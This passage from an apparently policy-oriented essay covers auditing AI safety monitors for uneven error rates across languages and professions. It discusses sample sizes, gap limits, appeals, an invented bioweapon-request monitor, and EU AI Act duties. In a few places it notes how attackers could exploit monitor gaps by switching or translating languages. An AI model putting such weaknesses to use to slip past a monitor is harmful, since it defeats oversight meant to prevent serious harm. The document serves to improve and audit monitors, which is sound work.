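The audit by Stranisci and colleagues shows why both figures are useful. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. At least one of the training-data filters had already flagged each of these sentences, so they weren't typical. A list of sexual words also flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of them may come from sexual content. If so, comparing sentences on the same subject would shrink the gap. But it would still matter that few of these sentences would remain in the filtered text used to train a model.

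People who know the subject should sort the requests into matched sets without seeing the monitor's scores. They shouldn't match on a feature, such as grammar, that may be causing the errors.

An operator with two figures may be tempted to advertise the smaller one. Printing both in the same table, with the matching method, makes this harder.

### How many items an audit needs

To tell apart two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an audit needs roughly this many items from each group:

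*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the gap is real, four in five audits will detect it.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Harmless items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Published tests often fall far short of this. The averages reported for one of *Poly-Guard*'s sets of legal content imply that it has only 40 harmless items, with five in most risk categories. If a monitor flags none of five harmless items, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%.

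The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If each tester writes *m* requests and the results for one tester's requests have a correlation of ρ, the auditor should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten requests per tester and a correlation of 0.1, *n* rises from 2,300 items to about 4,400.

An auditor can use fewer requests by translating the same harmless requests into a second language. Only the requests whose verdict changes then carry information about the gap in false positive rates. If translation raises the rate from 1% to 2% and never removes a flag, about 800 translated pairs are enough to detect the gap. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used translated requests in their tests of agent guards.

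An auditor may be unable to collect even 800 items from a small language community or a rare profession. The auditor should then publish the margin of error and describe the gap as unknown. Reporting "no significant gap" would be misleading if the audit was too small to find one.

### How large a gap is too large

Operators should set a limit on the gap before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that their monitor already meets. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* summarizes a similar approach for AI-content detectors, in which an institution sets a policy cap before choosing a threshold.

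As with detectors, the limits should cover both the ratio between groups and the size of the gap in percentage points. An operator might decide to review the monitor if any of these happens:

- A group's false positive rate is above 2%.
- A group's false positive rate is more than 1.5 times the reference group's, and at least 0.1 percentage points higher.
- A group's detection rate is more than 5 percentage points below the reference group's.

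Any such limits are partly arbitrary, like the conventional ones in educational testing. They should be stricter when a flag does more harm. A small group can cross a limit by chance, so crossing one should lead to a review rather than an automatic shutdown. The review can begin by testing more items.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit covers one version of a monitor, at one threshold, on one population. The monitor can make different mistakes after it is retrained. Even without retraining, its mistakes can change when the company launches in a new country or a new model takes over the monitored work.

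Each version of a monitor should be tested against the same fixed limits, not just compared with the version before it. Suppose every update raises one group's false positive rate by 7% relative to the reference group's. Each comparison with the previous version would show only a small change, but after ten updates the ratio between the two groups' rates would have nearly doubled.

Developers who update a monitor every week should still be able to audit each version, because most of the work is in collecting and labelling the test items, and software can rerun a finished test set automatically. The operator should keep part of the set away from the people who train the monitor, because a monitor trained on its own test items would look better than it is. Some items also need replacing regularly, because the way people write and the attacks they attempt change.

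### Evidence and appeal before a penalty

Dangerous requests are rare, so most flags are wrong even when a monitor's error rates are low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is below 1%.

A penalty is fair only if most of the evidence for it comes from something other than the monitor's flag. To be 90% sure that a flagged request is dangerous, the operator would need further evidence that is about 950 times as common with dangerous requests as with wrongly flagged harmless ones. A second monitor trained on similar data can't provide that, because it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A person's account history, their explanation or a check of their workplace might provide it. Garland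 likewise argues that universities shouldn't use a detector's score as the only evidence of misconduct.

The rule covers only penalties, so a monitor can still hold back one answer or pause one agent immediately. This matters because an attack can succeed in seconds, long before any hearing. The operator should have independent evidence before closing an account or telling an employer, and should then explain the reason clearly enough for the person to contest it. Repeated interruptions can also amount to a penalty. A biologist who loses every fifth answer has in effect lost the service, and should be able to appeal as well.

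### Garland's audit as a template

Garland proposes an audit for AI-content detectors that already follows several of these rules. Before using a detector, a university would take five steps:

1. Collect texts that students are known to have written, and sort them by first language, degree program, year of study and type of task.
2. Run the detector on each set and record its false positive rate.
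3. Report that rate next to the detection rate, measured on AI-written texts for the same kind of task.
4. Repeat these steps for every type of task.
5. Set thresholds separately for each combination of group and task, and don't use the detector where it fails.

Garland recommends measuring error rates directly, even though his theory concerns how closely a group's writing resembles AI output. That resemblance is hard to measure. If a classifier can tell the group's texts from AI texts with 75% accuracy, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.5. But his theory predicts many false flags only when the distance is small, and a classifier's poor accuracy can't prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might tell the texts apart.

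The first four steps work for a safety monitor with few changes. Harmless requests replace the students' texts, and dangerous requests replace the AI-written ones. Garland gives no sample sizes and no limit on the gap, so the operator has to set both.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is riskier for a monitor than for a detector. If requests in one language had a more lenient threshold, an attacker could switch to that language. When a monitor fails in one group, it is safer to retrain it or give its flags milder consequences.

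### An invented monitor

Suppose a chatbot company audits a monitor that detects requests for help with biological weapons. The company compares a reference group, general users who write in English, with general users who write in Spanish and with professional biologists who write in English.

| | General users, English | General users, Spanish | Biologists, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions wrongly flagged | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
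| Advanced biology questions wrongly flagged | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
| False positive rate | 0.95% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 95% interval | 0.8–1.2% | 1.7–2.2% | 3.7–4.5% |
| Raw gap, in percentage points | | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| Matched gap, in percentage points | | 0.95 | 0 |
| Dangerous requests caught | 190 of 200 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| 95% interval | 91–97% | 79–89% | 90–97% |

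The company finds the matched gap by standardization. If the English-speaking general users asked the biologists' mix of questions, their rate would be 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 5%, or 4.1%. This equals the biologists' rate, so the matched gap is zero.

The biologists have by far the larger raw gap, and it comes entirely from what they ask. The monitor is no more likely to flag a biologist's question than the same kind of question from anyone else, but it is poor at classifying advanced biology questions. The biologists' 4.1% rate still exceeds the 2% limit suggested above. The company could train the monitor on more harmless laboratory questions, or let verified laboratories use a version with fewer restrictions.

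The Spanish speakers' gap is smaller, but matching doesn't reduce it. The monitor wrongly flags the same kinds of questions twice as often in Spanish, and it also misses three times as many dangerous requests. Raising the threshold for Spanish would reduce the false flags but increase the misses, and lowering it would do the reverse.

The combination of errors also helps identify the cause. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a monitor can learn to treat a language as a sign of danger if its training data use that language mainly to disguise attacks. That mistake alone would make the monitor flag more Spanish requests, both harmless and dangerous. This monitor catches fewer of the dangerous ones, so it probably understands Spanish less well and needs better Spanish training data.

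An overall average would have hidden these differences. If 90% of harmless requests came from English-speaking general users, 9% from Spanish speakers and 1% from biologists, the overall false positive rate would be 1.07%, barely above the reference group's.

### Are there enough dangerous items?

Real attacks are so rare that a company may never see enough in one language to measure how often its monitor misses them. It can write test prompts instead. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* did this for misinformation and found that one version of Llama Guard flagged fewer than 10% of Igbo prompts, but often 30% to 50% or more in other languages. Telling a detection rate of 10% from one of 40% takes only about 30 prompts per language, while telling 80% from 90% takes about 200.

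The objection still applies to the rarest and worst attacks. Invented requests may be easier to catch than those of a skilled attacker who adapts to the monitor, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. Comparing groups on translations of the same requests partly avoids this problem, because the requests are equally artificial in every language. But this comparison can't show how the monitor would handle an attack nobody has imagined.

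### Does an audit require private data?

Many group audits need no personal data about users. An auditor can translate requests, or pay people in a given profession to write some. Auditing by disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation is harder, because participants have to reveal sensitive information and the law restricts its use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows companies to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. The AI Act had given this permission only to providers of systems it classes as high-risk. The amendment extends it to providers of other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, on the grounds that their systems can be biased too.

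This permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The company must control who can access the data, must not pass it on to others, and must delete it after correcting the bias. Under the regulation, this permission creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class.

### Would publishing the gaps help attackers?

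If an operator publishes a table showing that a monitor misses 15% of dangerous requests in Spanish and 5% in English, attackers can see which language to use. Operators can reduce this risk by publishing false positive rates for every group but sharing detection rates only with regulators and independent auditors until the weakness is fixed. Publishing only the false positive rates still carries some risk, because attackers may infer from a rate near zero that the monitor flags almost nothing in that language.

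Secrecy gives limited protection because attackers can translate a request into several languages and see which version gets through. If they all switched to Spanish, the hypothetical monitor would miss 15% of attacks instead of 5%. Security is therefore as strong a reason as fairness to measure misses by group.

### Is a missed catastrophe worse than any number of false alarms?

A missed biological attack could kill many people, while a false flag may cost someone a few minutes. If a miss does *M* units of harm and a false flag does *F*, an operator who wants to minimize expected harm should flag a request when the probability that it is dangerous is above

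*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The audit is still necessary, because this calculation works only if the estimated probability is accurate in every group.

False alarms can also cause misses. The monitor with a precision below 1% produces about 10,100 flags per million requests. If reviewers have time to check only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, they will see about nine of the 95 dangerous requests it caught. With fewer false alarms, they would find more.

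The argument also depends on what action follows a flag. Preventing an attack can justify delaying thousands of harmless answers, but the severity of the harm doesn't make a flag stronger evidence against the person who sent the request. Most monitors also look for lesser harms, such as insults, for which a miss isn't a million times worse than a false flag.

### What current law and standards require

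No law or standard seems to impose all eight rules on safety monitors. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems and haven't taken effect. Under Regulation 2026/1744, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

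The Act requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include its accuracy for the specific groups on which its provider intends it to be used, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4*. The instructions for customers must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", according to *Article 13*. A university could therefore receive less detail than a regulator.

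| Rule | Closest duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Purpose and actions | Instructions must state the intended purpose |
| Groups | Documentation must cover specific groups |
| Both kinds of error | Instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it |
| Raw and matched gaps | None |
| Number of items | Test data must be representative, but there is no minimum number |
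| Limit on the gap | No figure |
| Repeated audits | Providers must monitor the system after selling it |
| Evidence and appeal | Human oversight and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* adds the general aim that high-risk systems should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The lack of figures is partly deliberate. The Act covers so many technologies and uses that general criteria for accuracy are inherently difficult to set, as the think tank CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) points out. Rules for one kind of system, such as safety monitors, could be more specific.

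Most safety monitors probably fall outside the high-risk class. Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, lists the eight areas the Act covers, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and filtering a general chatbot isn't one of them. A monitor could still qualify depending on its use. The employment area, for example, includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior, which might cover an employer's monitor that assesses how staff use an AI agent.

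AI-content detectors for coursework also seem to fall outside the part of the Act that covers cheating. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that watches students during an exam as high-risk. They exclude software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism after submission, because nobody supervised the writing and the software doesn't watch the student live. They don't mention AI-content detectors here, but the same reasoning would apply. This distinction is odd, because a false flag on an essay can lead to the same penalty as one in an exam.

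The exclusion may be incomplete. The draft also classifies a system as high-risk if it evaluates students' learning in a way that affects their final grades, and a student could argue that a detector does this when a flag leads to a mark of zero. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

Under the Act, police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects. This is the Act's clearest precedent for requiring independent evidence. The Act could extend the same principle to account bans and misconduct findings, but currently does not.

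From 2 December 2026, a new provision of the Act bans AI systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Regulation 2026/1744 lists content filters as one possible safeguard. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies therefore have a legal reason to measure how much a filter misses. The ban doesn't require them to measure how often the filter blocks harmless images, or whose images those are.

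American guidance is even looser. In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but sets no maximum gap in error rates and no minimum sample size.

Guidance for schools and universities mostly concerns how people should use AI systems. The European Commission's updated guidelines for teachers include questions about human oversight, fairness and accountability, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. The higher education ombudsman for England and Wales goes further by asking universities to consider possible bias against disabled students and non-native writers. A university can't assess that bias properly without error rates for those groups, but the ombudsman's guidance doesn't oblige vendors to supply them.
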